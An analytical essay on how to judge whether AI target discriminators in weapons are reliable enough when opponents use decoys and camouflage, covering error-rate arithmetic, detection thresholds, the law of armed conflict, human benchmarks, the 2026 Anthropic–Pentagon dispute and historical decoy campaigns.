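# What evidence could show that an AI target discriminator is reliable enough under deception

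## Target discriminators, deception and promises that depend on reliability

A target discriminator is the part of a weapon system that distinguishes the objects a commander intends to attack, and may lawfully attack, from decoys, civilian objects and friendly forces. It consists of sensors and the software that interprets their data. Some discriminators respond to a single kind of signal, such as enemy radar transmissions. Others use neural networks trained on images of particular vehicles or aircraft.

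In February 2026, it became a matter of public dispute how reliable a discriminator must be before it may work without a person's approval. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying the models were not yet reliable enough. Such a refusal is a conditional commitment, a promise not to allow a use of AI until someone has shown a stated capability or reliability. What the promise rules out depends on what evidence would satisfy it, and in war that evidence has to account for an opponent who is trying to make the discriminator fail.

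### What a discriminator measures and how it decides

A camera records visible light, which gives the software shape, colour and texture, but very little at night or through smoke. An infrared sensor records heat, works in the dark and can show that an engine is running. Radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, which gives an object's distance and speed and, with enough processing, a coarse picture of it. A passive radar seeker transmits nothing and homes on the signals of an enemy radar. All of these sensors measure only light, heat or radio energy, and the software has to infer from those measurements whether an object is a missile launcher.

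Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons, described an old and a new design to Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. In the old design, which dates from the 1980s, a pilot launches a missile towards an enemy radar that the pilot believes is a legitimate target. Nobody controls the missile after launch. After a certain distance its seeker switches on, detects a radar and steers the missile into it. The new design is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. It checks images with a classifier for, say, Russian tanks, and attacks when it finds a match. Some Ukrainian weapons can already finish an attack alone if jamming cuts the data link in the last kilometre.

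Horowitz also noted that the radar might stand on top of a school or a hospital. The seeker would then identify its target correctly, but the attack could still be unlawful. Recognising a type of object is only part of deciding whether it is a legitimate target. With weapons like these, a commander has to make the rest of that decision beforehand, by choosing where and when the weapon may search.

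The software gives each object a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how closely its sensor data resemble the target. Someone sets a threshold, such as 0.8, and the system flags every object that scores at or above it. A flag leads to an attack if the weapon is autonomous, while in other systems a person reviews the object first.

The discriminator can go wrong in two ways. A false engagement is an attack on an object that is not the intended, lawful target, such as a decoy, a civilian object or a friendly unit. A miss is a real target that the discriminator fails to recognise. Raising the score threshold for engagement reduces false engagements but increases misses. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the scores of targets never overlap with those of other objects.

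A score of 0.95 means a 95% probability that the object is a target only if someone has compared scores with outcomes on objects like those in the field. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Cummings writes that computer vision very commonly assigns a wrong label with high confidence, and gives the example of a drone that labels a truck as a tank. Raising the score threshold does little to prevent this error, because the truck scores as high as a tank would.

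Cummings's evidence on misses and false detections comes from the public crash record of self-driving cars, and nobody in those crashes was trying to fool the software. In March 2023 a car operated by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The sensors had detected the bus, but the software misidentified it because of the flexible joint in its middle and filtered out the rear section. Cummings attributes about 10% of the crashes in the federal data to missed objects, and twice as many to false detections, in which a car brakes hard for something that is not there.

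### What the opponent wants from a deception

An opponent who hides a real target wants the discriminator to miss it. Covering a launcher, cooling it, breaking up its outline or disguising it as a harmless lorry all lower the score the discriminator gives it.

A decoy is an object or signal that the opponent makes to pass for a real target and draw fire away from it. Attacking a decoy wastes the attacker's money, munitions and time, but it does not necessarily hurt anyone.

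An opponent can also make protected or friendly objects look like targets, so that the weapon kills civilians or the attacker's own troops. The opponent may want the casualties for their political effect, or may want the attacker to lose trust in the weapon and switch it off. A deception method is a distinct way of fooling the discriminator, such as a type of decoy, a camouflage pattern or a false signal. An opponent can use many different methods to pursue any one of these aims.

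Suspicion of deception causes errors too. Cummings recalls that during the 1991 Gulf War the United States bombed a plant in Iraq although a sign outside, in English, identified it as a baby milk factory. American officials called the sign a ruse and the plant a biological weapons facility, and people still argue over whether it was a legitimate target. If the officials were wrong, the attackers destroyed a protected object partly because they expected deception. Engineers can make disguise less effective by having a discriminator give less weight to evidence of civilian use, but this will expose more real civilian sites to attack.

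### A search among 1,000 objects

Suppose that an area holds 1,000 objects: 20 missile launchers, 60 decoys and 920 civilian vehicles. The discriminator flags 95% of the launchers, 50% of the decoys and 1% of the civilian vehicles. The expected number of flags is

(0.95 × 20) + (0.50 × 60) + (0.01 × 920) = 19 + 30 + 9.2 = 58.2

Launchers account for 19 of these 58 flags, or about a third. A weapon that attacked every flagged object would strike about 39 wrong objects along with the 19 launchers. Without the decoys, the same sensors, software and threshold would produce 28 flags, and two thirds of them would be launchers.

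Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The discriminator sorts about 960 of the 1,000 objects correctly (96%), but one that never flagged anything would score 98% and miss every launcher. Launchers are so rare in the area that even a 1% error rate on civilian vehicles would produce nine mistaken flags, about half the number of flags that launchers produce.

The same arithmetic covers the other aims of deception and a change of threshold, which the table treats as separate cases. In one, camouflage lowers the flag rate for launchers from 95% to 50%. In another, the opponent alters 50 of the civilian vehicles so that the system flags half of those 50. In a third, the operator raises the threshold, and the flag rates fall to 80% for launchers, 25% for decoys and 0.2% for civilian vehicles. All these rates are invented for illustration.

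| Situation | Launchers flagged | Decoys flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Launchers as share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 19 | 30 | 9 | 33% |
| No decoys present | 19 | 0 | 9 | 67% |
| Camouflage on the launchers | 10 | 30 | 9 | 20% |
| 50 civilian vehicles altered | 19 | 30 | 34 | 23% |
| Higher threshold | 16 | 15 | 2 | 49% |

The higher threshold spares most of the civilian vehicles and raises the share of launchers among the selected targets, but the discriminator misses four launchers instead of one. Whether that is better depends on what a surviving launcher can do and how many errors of each kind are acceptable, which is a matter of law and policy as well as engineering.

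The opponent can produce the other changes without any access to the discriminator. Better decoys are flagged more often, and cheaper ones can be deployed in larger numbers. With 120 decoys in the area instead of 60, the share of launchers drops to 22%. So a tester who reports only the 95% flag rate for launchers and the 1% rate for civilian vehicles leaves out the flag rate and number of decoys, which determine whether most attacks hit a real target.

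### Promises to wait

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's large language model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for defence users always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, asked the company to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

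The company's chief executive gave his reasons publicly on 26 February 2026, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets", might prove critical for national defence, but that "today, frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power them. Frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose models. He added that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, and that the department had not accepted.

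The word "today" makes this a conditional commitment, but Amodei named no test that would show the models had become reliable enough, and he did not mention deception. In earlier emails, which the court summarised, he had told the Pentagon that the company's limits came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer knows things about its model's failures that a customer does not, which is a reason to take the warning seriously, but an outsider cannot work out from it which result would change his mind.

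Anthropic could hardly gather the missing evidence of reliability by itself. The court treated it as undisputed that the company cannot see the department's prompts to Claude and cannot enforce its usage policy by technical means. Before each new model is deployed, the department and outside cloud providers test it on prompts that imitate real applications and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations. A company in this position can promise to wait until a system is reliable, but it needs the customer's data to determine when that is.

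Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, wants a wider prohibition and is more definite about when it should end. She proposes that governments and other organisations bar generative AI from controlling, directing, guiding or governing any weapon, on board or remotely, until researchers can model and predict hallucinations, which are outputs that the model has fabricated in whole or in part. She does not expect anyone to eliminate hallucinations, but she would require developers to know when they are likely, so that they can respond. For example, if a car's software tends to see phantom objects among the shadows of a tunnel, brighter headlights might help. She thinks human supervision does not solve the problem, because operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure tend to follow the machine without question, which psychologists call automation bias.

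Many of her error rates come from studies of GPT-4, a model several generations old by late 2026, so they can't be used to judge current systems. The demand for prediction does not depend on them. Cummings also overgeneralizes when she describes neural networks as non-deterministic, giving different outputs each time for the same input. That is often true of chatbots, whose software picks words partly at random, but an image classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same image the same score, and Horowitz calls the tank-hunting kind deterministic. The score is hard to predict when an image is unlike those in the training data. Her condition therefore makes sense for ordinary classifiers as well, although her moratorium covers only generative AI.

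A model that predicts errors from shadows or a low sun also does not account for an opponent. It describes errors that occur by accident. An opponent who learned of the same weakness could arrange the shadows, and could search for other weaknesses that the model does not cover. Predicting hallucinations in peacetime data may be necessary for reliability under deception, but it would not be sufficient.

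Cummings acknowledges that a moratorium may prevent developers from gaining the experience needed to end it. Developers found out how common phantom braking was only when they collected data from real roads, and she doubts that anyone could bring generative AI in weapons to maturity in simulation alone. To address this, she proposes a national research programme on hallucinations, a new science of testing, and physical ranges where developers can expose systems to rare situations under controlled conditions. The ranges would be very expensive, and she suggests that government and industry share the cost.

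### The replies

Horowitz disliked Anthropic's vocabulary but did not dispute its position. He complained of the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" that "nobody knows what they mean". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also sees no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" covers.

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, as summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A human-supervised system does the same while an operator watches and can halt it. A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Amodei's description is close to the directive's definition of an autonomous system,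 which weakens Horowitz's complaint somewhat, but the word "entirely" makes it ambiguous. Under the directive, the munition that hunts for tanks is autonomous because it picks the individual tank. Under Amodei's wording, someone could argue that humans were not entirely out of the loop, because a person chose the area, the type of target and the moment of launch. The two readings call for tests of different systems.

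Horowitz also replied that language models are the wrong tool for this job. He thought Anthropic was probably right about their limits, and said this was why the Pentagon was not putting them into autonomous weapons or, as far as he knew, asking to. These weapons generally operate without a data link, so a model that runs only in a data centre cannot serve as the discriminator. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service also knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon was using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

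If this is right, Anthropic withheld something that nobody had yet requested, and its promise does not cover the narrow classifiers that armed forces are more likely to use. Such work is already under way. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described a congressional watchdog's survey of Pentagon AI projects that included counter-camouflage and target recognition. Using a narrow classifier does not settle whether the system is reliable, because it also has a threshold and an error rate on decoys, and an opponent can study it too.

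Horowitz expects armed forces to answer that question responsibly, because commanders and operators whose lives depend on a weapon want one that works. He would call an autonomous weapon ready when it is at least as good as existing weapons. Commanders and operators have a strong incentive to prevent misses and attacks on friendly units. Their incentive to prevent attacks on civilians is probably weaker, because civilian deaths do not put the operator at risk, and there law and procedure provide the protection. Horowitz acknowledges that he assumes the Pentagon follows its own rules. Eisner's report gives some reason for caution, because officials told the watchdog that AI projects do not always follow the department's guidelines closely.

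The Pentagon's case concerned who decides how the military uses AI. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made it on a podcast, which SecurityWeek reported in *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He said he had put scenarios to the company one at a time, beginning with a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds for a response, and Anthropic had offered an exception for each. He called this unworkable because "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for. In a court declaration he added that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. Anthropic disputes parts of his account of the talks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the point more bluntly when he met Amodei on 24 February, saying that other vendors "would never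 hold any veto power" over the department.

This objection to lists of exceptions is hard to answer, because a commander cannot telephone a supplier with 90 seconds left and a supplier cannot foresee every weapon. But it does not show that the models are reliable enough. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at the same meeting, according to the company's undisputed account. Michael's examples are also among the easier ones for a discriminator. He called an automatic response to the missile low-risk because it would take place in space, and he asked who could oppose a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. A false engagement in space may kill nobody, but an interceptor fired at a decoy is no longer available for the warhead, and a laser over a base must still avoid hitting friendly aircraft.

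Michael said that the military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. But in an email, he rejected a line between defensive and offensive weapons, The Next Web reported in *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). A commitment tied to demonstrated reliability would avoid both that line and the list of exceptions, since it could apply to any weapon that passed testing. But it would need a different list, of the targets, surroundings and deception methods that the tests covered, because no test covers them all.

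After Anthropic refused the department's terms, Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of defence work, and the company sued. A federal appeals panel in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court is likely to do so. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed that case as open in November. The California court had ruled for Anthropic in August on a separate designation under a different law.

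## How few errors would be enough

Amodei did not say how many errors a weapon could make and still be reliable enough. A number alone would not have been enough, because the same errors can give a tiny or a large error rate, depending on what the tester divides them by.

### A number, a unit and a named error

In the earlier example of a search among 1,000 objects, the discriminator flagged about nine of the 920 civilian vehicles. If the weapon attacked everything it flagged, a tester could correctly report these errors as 0.9% of the objects seen, 16% of the attacks, or nine civilian vehicles per search. The result also depends on which errors the tester counts. If the tester includes attacks on decoys, the same weapon makes 39 errors per search, and two thirds of its attacks are wrong.

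Human error rates have the same problem. *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing upon an unarmed person* (Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a drill in which 24 American soldiers and Marines, armed with non-lethal training rounds, each had to clear a building that held one armed attacker and two unarmed people. Before a close-combat course, seven of the 24 (29%) fired at an unarmed person. One of them fired at both, making eight shootings in 48 encounters with an unarmed person (17%). All 24 also shot the armed attacker, so eight of the 32 people fired at (25%) were unarmed.

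Error rates per object are the easiest to misread, because a very low rate can still mean frequent errors. A weapon that wrongly attacks one in 10,000 of the civilian vehicles it sees would attack about one a day when watching a road that carries 10,000 of them a day.

A usable requirement might therefore be that, in open country by day and against listed types of decoy, no more than one attack in 200 strikes a civilian vehicle and the weapon finds at least 80% of the launchers. The second condition is necessary because a weapon that never fires would meet the first.

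### Where to set the threshold

How much tightening one half of such a requirement makes the other harder to meet depends on how well the discriminator separates targets from everything else. *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998), a US Air Force study of people reading radar images, explains this with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that the scores of non-targets and targets form two bell curves of the same width, with the targets' curve further up the scale. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′. It runs from 0, for an observer who cannot tell targets from other objects, to about 4, which is close to perfect. Changing the score threshold for calling something a target does not change d′.

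The table gives the share of real targets found at three rates of false flags, calculated from those two curves.

| Non-targets flagged | d′ = 2 | d′ = 3 | d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 96% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 37% | 75% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 46% | 82% |

With a d′ of 3, cutting false flags from 10% to 0.1% raises the share of targets missed from 4% to more than 50%. Good decoys make this trade-off worse because they score close to real targets, so a d′ measured against ordinary lorries does not hold for them.

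The right place for the threshold depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that an object is a target, *B* the benefit of attacking a real one, and *C* the cost of a false engagement. Holding fire counts as zero, so *B* includes whatever harm a surviving target would go on to do. An attack gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worth making only if

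*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

If a false engagement does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, the true probability *p*, not the raw score, must exceed 10/11, or about 91%. If it does a hundred times as much harm, *p* must exceed 100/101, or about 99%.

Targets are usually rare, which makes such probabilities hard to reach. In the search example there were 20 launchers and 980 other objects, so the odds that any one object was a launcher began at 1 to 49. Raising those odds to 10 to 1 requires sensor evidence that is 490 times as likely to appear when the object is a launcher as when it is something else, and raising them to 100 to 1 requires evidence that is 4,900 times as likely. The discriminator flagged 95% of the launchers and 4% of everything else, so a flag was only about 24 times as likely for a launcher. That is too low by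 a factor of about 20 for odds of 10 to 1, and about 200 for odds of 100 to 1.

The formula also gives every false engagement the same weight. Suppose instead that the harm from wasting a missile on a decoy is a fifth of *B*, and the harm from attacking a civilian vehicle is ten times *B*. With the higher threshold in the earlier table, the weapon hits 16 launchers, 15 decoys and about two civilian vehicles. The harm is 3*B* from the decoys and about 18*B* from the civilian vehicles, which is more than the 16*B* gained from the launchers. Halving the number of civilian vehicles hit would bring the harm below the gain, but halving the number of decoys hit would not.

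Missing a warhead can also be worse than firing at a decoy. If an interceptor costs a tenth of what a warhead would destroy, and there are interceptors to spare, then under the formula it is worth firing at anything with more than a 9% chance of being a warhead. Nobody would object to that in empty space, but over a town the same formula would justify attacking an object that was probably civilian if the possible target were valuable enough.

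### What the law requires

The law of armed conflict rules out that bargain. Its main text on the subject is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage at the time.

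Under article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. In the formula, these rules set a minimum for *p* that applies whatever the value of *B*.

Article 57 also requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must call it off if the target turns out not to be military. Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

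None of these articles specifies an error rate, and deriving one from them would be difficult. The duty of distinction governs what an attacker knowingly aims at, so a soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake has not necessarily broken it. An army that obeys the law therefore still hits some wrong objects. Conversely, a low error rate, such as one in 10,000 attacks, does not make it lawful to attack a building that the commander knows is a school.

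Article 50 doesn't set a numerical threshold for "doubt" either. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. One officer might feel substantial doubt at a 10% chance that a person is a civilian, and another only at 40%. The studies in *What I don't know can hurt you* also found that people often assume unidentified bystanders in a war zone are combatants, which is the opposite of what article 50 requires.

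How much error is acceptable depends on the alternatives. A 2% chance of error might be acceptable when a commander has one sensor and a minute to decide, but unacceptable when a second drone could take a closer look. Each state conducts its own weapons review, and the review has no pass mark. The Pentagon's directive likewise instructs designers to minimize "unintended engagements" but sets no maximum number.

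Error rates are still legally relevant evidence. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a 2025 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun write that the legal concern about autonomous weapons is whether users can reasonably foresee and control their effects. A commander who does not know how often, or under what conditions, a discriminator mistakes a bus for a launcher can hardly foresee what it will attack.

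### How well people do

Since the law gives no figure, many people look to human performance for one. Armies have measured it for decades, mostly in good viewing conditions. Haverland and Maxey (1978), in *Problems in Helicopter Gunnery*, showed US helicopter crew members scale models of five armoured vehicles at simulated distances of 3,000 and 4,000 metres. In the main experiment, 20 crew members viewed the models through an attack helicopter's gunsight. Before training, they correctly told friendly vehicles from enemy 76% to 96% of the time, depending on the vehicle, and named the exact type 48% to 77% of the time. After brief training, they were right nearly every time. The experiment left out camouflage, partial cover, vibration and bad weather.

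Vehicles are harder to identify in thermal images. See and colleagues describe an experiment in which 18 tank gunners viewed thermal images of 15 Russian and American vehicles. When the gunners named a specific vehicle, they were right 55% of the time, and they mostly confused vehicles that had similar parts.

Training mainly helps soldiers identify the vehicles they trained on. Dyer and O'Kane, in *CVIPlus*, tested a US Army computer course on thermal images with groups of 24, 35 and 67 soldiers. Identification scores rose by an average of 34% for vehicles in the course and 6% for other vehicles. A tester who compares a classifier with soldiers therefore has to decide which vehicles both are trained on.

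Even trained shooters can make many errors in poor light. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, Kogler (2003) had 12 American military police fire live ammunition at pop-up silhouettes 75 to 200 metres away. Each silhouette appeared for three or four seconds, and only its camouflage pattern showed whether it was a friend or a threat. When the shooters wore goggles that let through 2% of the light, which made it about as dark as dusk, they fired at 68% of the friendly silhouettes. With an electronic aid that recognized every friend, they fired at none in 180 presentations. An aid that recognized only three friends in five led to more mistakes in dim light, because the shooters relied on it when they could not see. In all conditions, they missed about one threat in ten.

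Stress and expectation also affect the decision to shoot. None of the soldiers in the 2021 building drill fired at an unarmed person after their course, but Biggs and colleagues had no control group and ran too few trials to show that the error had become rare. For *Heart rate of fire* (2024), Biggs, Jensen and Kelly put 18 volunteers from the community around an air base through a Marine Corps shooting simulator. The volunteers shot at a non-hostile person in 74 of the 409 scenarios that contained one, or 18%. They were not soldiers, and the researchers had made hostile people common to build up the urge to fire.

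The figures for finding a missile launcher among look-alikes come closest to a test with decoys. See and colleagues gave ten operators 1,560 simulated radar images each and asked whether a launcher was present. Some images also contained cargo trucks. The trucks did not change how often operators found the launcher or raised a false alarm, though having two or three trucks in an image slowed them down. Dense background vegetation and head-on or tail-on views reduced their accuracy. The researchers suspected that the trucks' radar returns were too different from the launcher's to confuse the operators.

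Even this experiment did not test deception. The trucks were ordinary vehicles, not built to resemble a launcher, and the camouflage in Kogler's study served as a label. Trained people do fall for decoys, as NATO pilots did in Kosovo, but none of these experiments measured how often. To claim that a discriminator performs as well as people under deception, testers would have to show the same decoys to the discriminator and to people.

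In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ray Ramos describes a mistake made by the experienced US Army Ranger platoon he led in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. In the twentieth hour of a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The incident shows that several reports can agree and all be wrong, but it cannot provide an error rate, because nobody counted the decisions that platoon leaders in similar positions got right.

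### As good as people

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued for years that human performance is the right standard. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* sets the bar at obeying the law of war better than humans do, without doing the mission less well. *Question autonomous systems is not why but how* sets it at causing fewer noncombatant casualties than soldiers do. If a machine could do that, Arkin thinks there might even be a moral duty to use it.

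Arkin's best reason is that a machine does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. For a soldier who may die if he hesitates, *B* includes his own life. If he values it as highly as a bystander's, *C* equals *B*, and he will shoot at anything more than 50% likely to be an enemy. Taking his life out of *B* raises the threshold, so civilians would be safer even if the machine identified targets no better than he did. Arkin also expects machines to avoid fear, anger and the habit of fitting new information to old beliefs. He says investigators blame that habit for the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

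This advantage disappears when the weapon is guarding other people, and a human operator at a safe distance has it too. Arkin himself expects machines to reach his standard in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily", and he lists target discrimination among the unsolved problems. He supports a moratorium until the machines meet international standards.

The larger difficulty is deciding which people to compare with. A classifier that names 80% of vehicles correctly is more accurate than Haverland and Maxey's crews before training, but less accurate than the same crews afterwards. A system that shoots at a third of friendly silhouettes would have half the error rate of Kogler's shooters in the dark, but would do far worse than the same shooters with a reliable aid. The fair comparison for an autonomous weapon is a trained person with the best available equipment, facing the same objects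 in the same conditions. Testers should also compare the two at the same miss rate, since either can reduce its false engagements by shooting less.

### Much better than people

Requiring an AI discriminator to match people's average error rate may still be too lenient, because copies of a program are identical, unlike soldiers. Suppose 100 weapons each have a 1% chance of error. If their errors are independent, about one weapon errs on a typical occasion, and ten almost never do. If the weapons are identical and all meet the same kind of object, usually none errs, but 1% of the time all 100 do, which gives the same average. An opponent who discovers an object that fools them can deliberately cause all 100 to err at once.

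Buying software from several suppliers may improve reliability less than expected, because the different products can make the same errors. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, trained neural networks with different designs and different data. Even among the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was about 0.60. At that correlation, two networks that are each wrong 1% of the time would both be wrong about 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. These were small networks that classified handwritten characters and simple pictures, so the figure may not apply to military sensors.

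Gottschalk and colleagues also assume that people want robots to fail at least 10 to 100 times less often than humans do. They were writing about cars, and they acknowledge that they have no deeper ethical or scientific justification for the factor. Requiring a fixed factor can do harm. If soldiers would hit 100 civilians in a campaign and a weapon would hit 50, requiring a tenfold improvement would rule out the weapon, and 50 more civilians would be hit.

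That objection is strong if the figure of 50 is trustworthy. If the figure comes from tests where nobody tried hard to fool the weapon, a margin is sensible, but the margin should shrink as the evidence improves. People share flaws too, as Ramos's platoon did, and engineers can correct a software fault in every copy once they know about it. So the main reason for a stricter standard is the number of attacks that could go wrong before anyone notices. Limiting that number would address the danger more directly than improving the average tenfold.

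### No error rate is low enough

Some critics accept no error rate as low enough for attacks on people. Human Rights Watch, in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), calls for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. It argues that these weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants because they cannot understand subtle signs of human intention. It adds that biased algorithms could put women, people of colour and people with disabilities at greater risk, and that it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable for what an opaque system did.

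The claims about civilians and bias are predictions that good enough test results could in principle refute. The claim about accountability would still apply at a very low error rate, because someone would have to answer for the remaining errors. Another objection would rule out even a perfect discriminator. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, describes the view that a decision to kill requires a combatant who can suffer psychologically and who risks sacrifice, which no machine can do. Heller disputes such arguments. One difficulty with them is that a gunner who shells a map reference from 20 kilometres away may risk little and never see who dies, yet few people think that only hand-to-hand killing is permissible.

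There is also a practical reason to treat people separately. Testers can record and label a launcher's shape, but whether an attacker may lawfully shoot a person can depend on what that person is doing and whether he is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. If the testers cannot tell which, they have no correct answer to score the discriminator against.

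Ramos would keep the lethal decision with people in close ground combat, but he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. This is consistent with *Stop Saying "AI"*, in which Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that a system by itself rarely shows whether its use is permissible, and that the context and limits of use usually matter far more. A government could object to autonomous weapons that hunt people and still allow ones that hunt launchers, radars and ships. It would then need to set an acceptable error rate for those weapons and decide how much the distinction between people and equipment matters when a launcher has a crew.

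## What decoys and camouflage have done in war

Armies have long hidden their equipment and built imitations of it, so aircrews and air-defence crews have had to tell real targets from false ones thousands of times. Calculating their error rate requires knowing what each object really was, and investigators have rarely managed to find that out afterwards.

### Decoy fires in Britain

In September 1939 the British government gave Colonel John Turner, an engineer and retired Air Ministry officer, the job of misleading German bombers. His programme imitated airfields by day and night, and later factories, city lighting and burning towns, according to yeovilhistory.info's *Yeovil's Starfish Site, Sf42*. Crews at the large decoy fire sites, called Starfish sites, were to light the fires after the first wave of bombers had attacked, so that later waves would mistake the decoy for the burning target,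 as the military historian Peter Doyle explains in Goldsmiths' *New research sheds light on forgotten WWII decoy sites*.

At the Starfish decoy sites, the discriminator was a bomber crew looking for a glow on the ground. WordDisk's *Starfish site* gives one estimate that the decoys drew about 968 tons of bombs. When archaeologists excavated the original site in the Mendip Hills in 1992, they found no bomb craters. The estimate can still be right, since that site may have failed while others worked.

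The tonnage is weak evidence of how often crews were fooled. A bomb in a field near a decoy may have come from a crew that mistook the fire for a city, or from one that was lost or dropped its load early. To separate these cases, a historian would have to compare the decoy sites with similar countryside that had no decoy. The estimate also leaves out crews who saw a decoy fire, recognised it and flew on. It therefore suggests that decoys worked on people at night, but it doesn't show how often.

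### The hunt for Iraqi missile launchers

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from launchers built on heavy trucks. The American-led coalition sent aircraft to find the launchers. Iraqi crews hid them, drove off within minutes of firing, and scattered decoys around the launch areas. UN observers, who later oversaw the destruction of launchers and decoys, reported that nobody could tell the best decoys from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards. The patrolling aircraft usually stayed above 15,000 feet, at least 200 times that distance.

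During the Gulf War, aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile Scud launchers. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned after the war, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Its summary report, by Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen (1993), concluded that most, if not all, of the reported launchers had been decoys, vehicles such as tanker trucks that looked the same as launchers on infrared and radar, or other objects that gave off similar signals (reproduced in Frontline's *weapons*). UN inspectors also found no hard evidence that aircraft had destroyed a launcher, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*.

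A count of the launchers supports this. Iraq probably began the war with no more than about 35 of them, and at least 19 survived. Even if aircraft had destroyed all the others, only 16 of the 80 claims could have been separate, real kills. The other 64, or four in five, must have been mistakes or repeat claims. Some of those may have been hits on launchers for shorter-range rockets, which were real military targets but not the ones the pilots reported.

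The count does not show how many of the mistakes were due to decoys. A declassified US intelligence assessment of November 1991, *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM*, attributed the false targets to both decoys and Iraq's preference for operating in areas with many other vehicles. On 30 January 1991 the US command showed reporters a video from an F-15E and said that at least three of the vehicles in it, and perhaps seven, were mobile launchers. They were probably commercial fuel trucks, which, unlike decoys, may have civilian drivers.

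That video was good evidence that the bombs had hit something, but it came from the aircraft whose crew had mistaken the trucks for launchers, so anyone who watched it was likely to make the same mistake. A missing wreck also didn't prove that no launcher had been hit. The intelligence assessment called damage assessment "extremely difficult" because Iraqi crews could quickly move or hide a launcher that had been hit.

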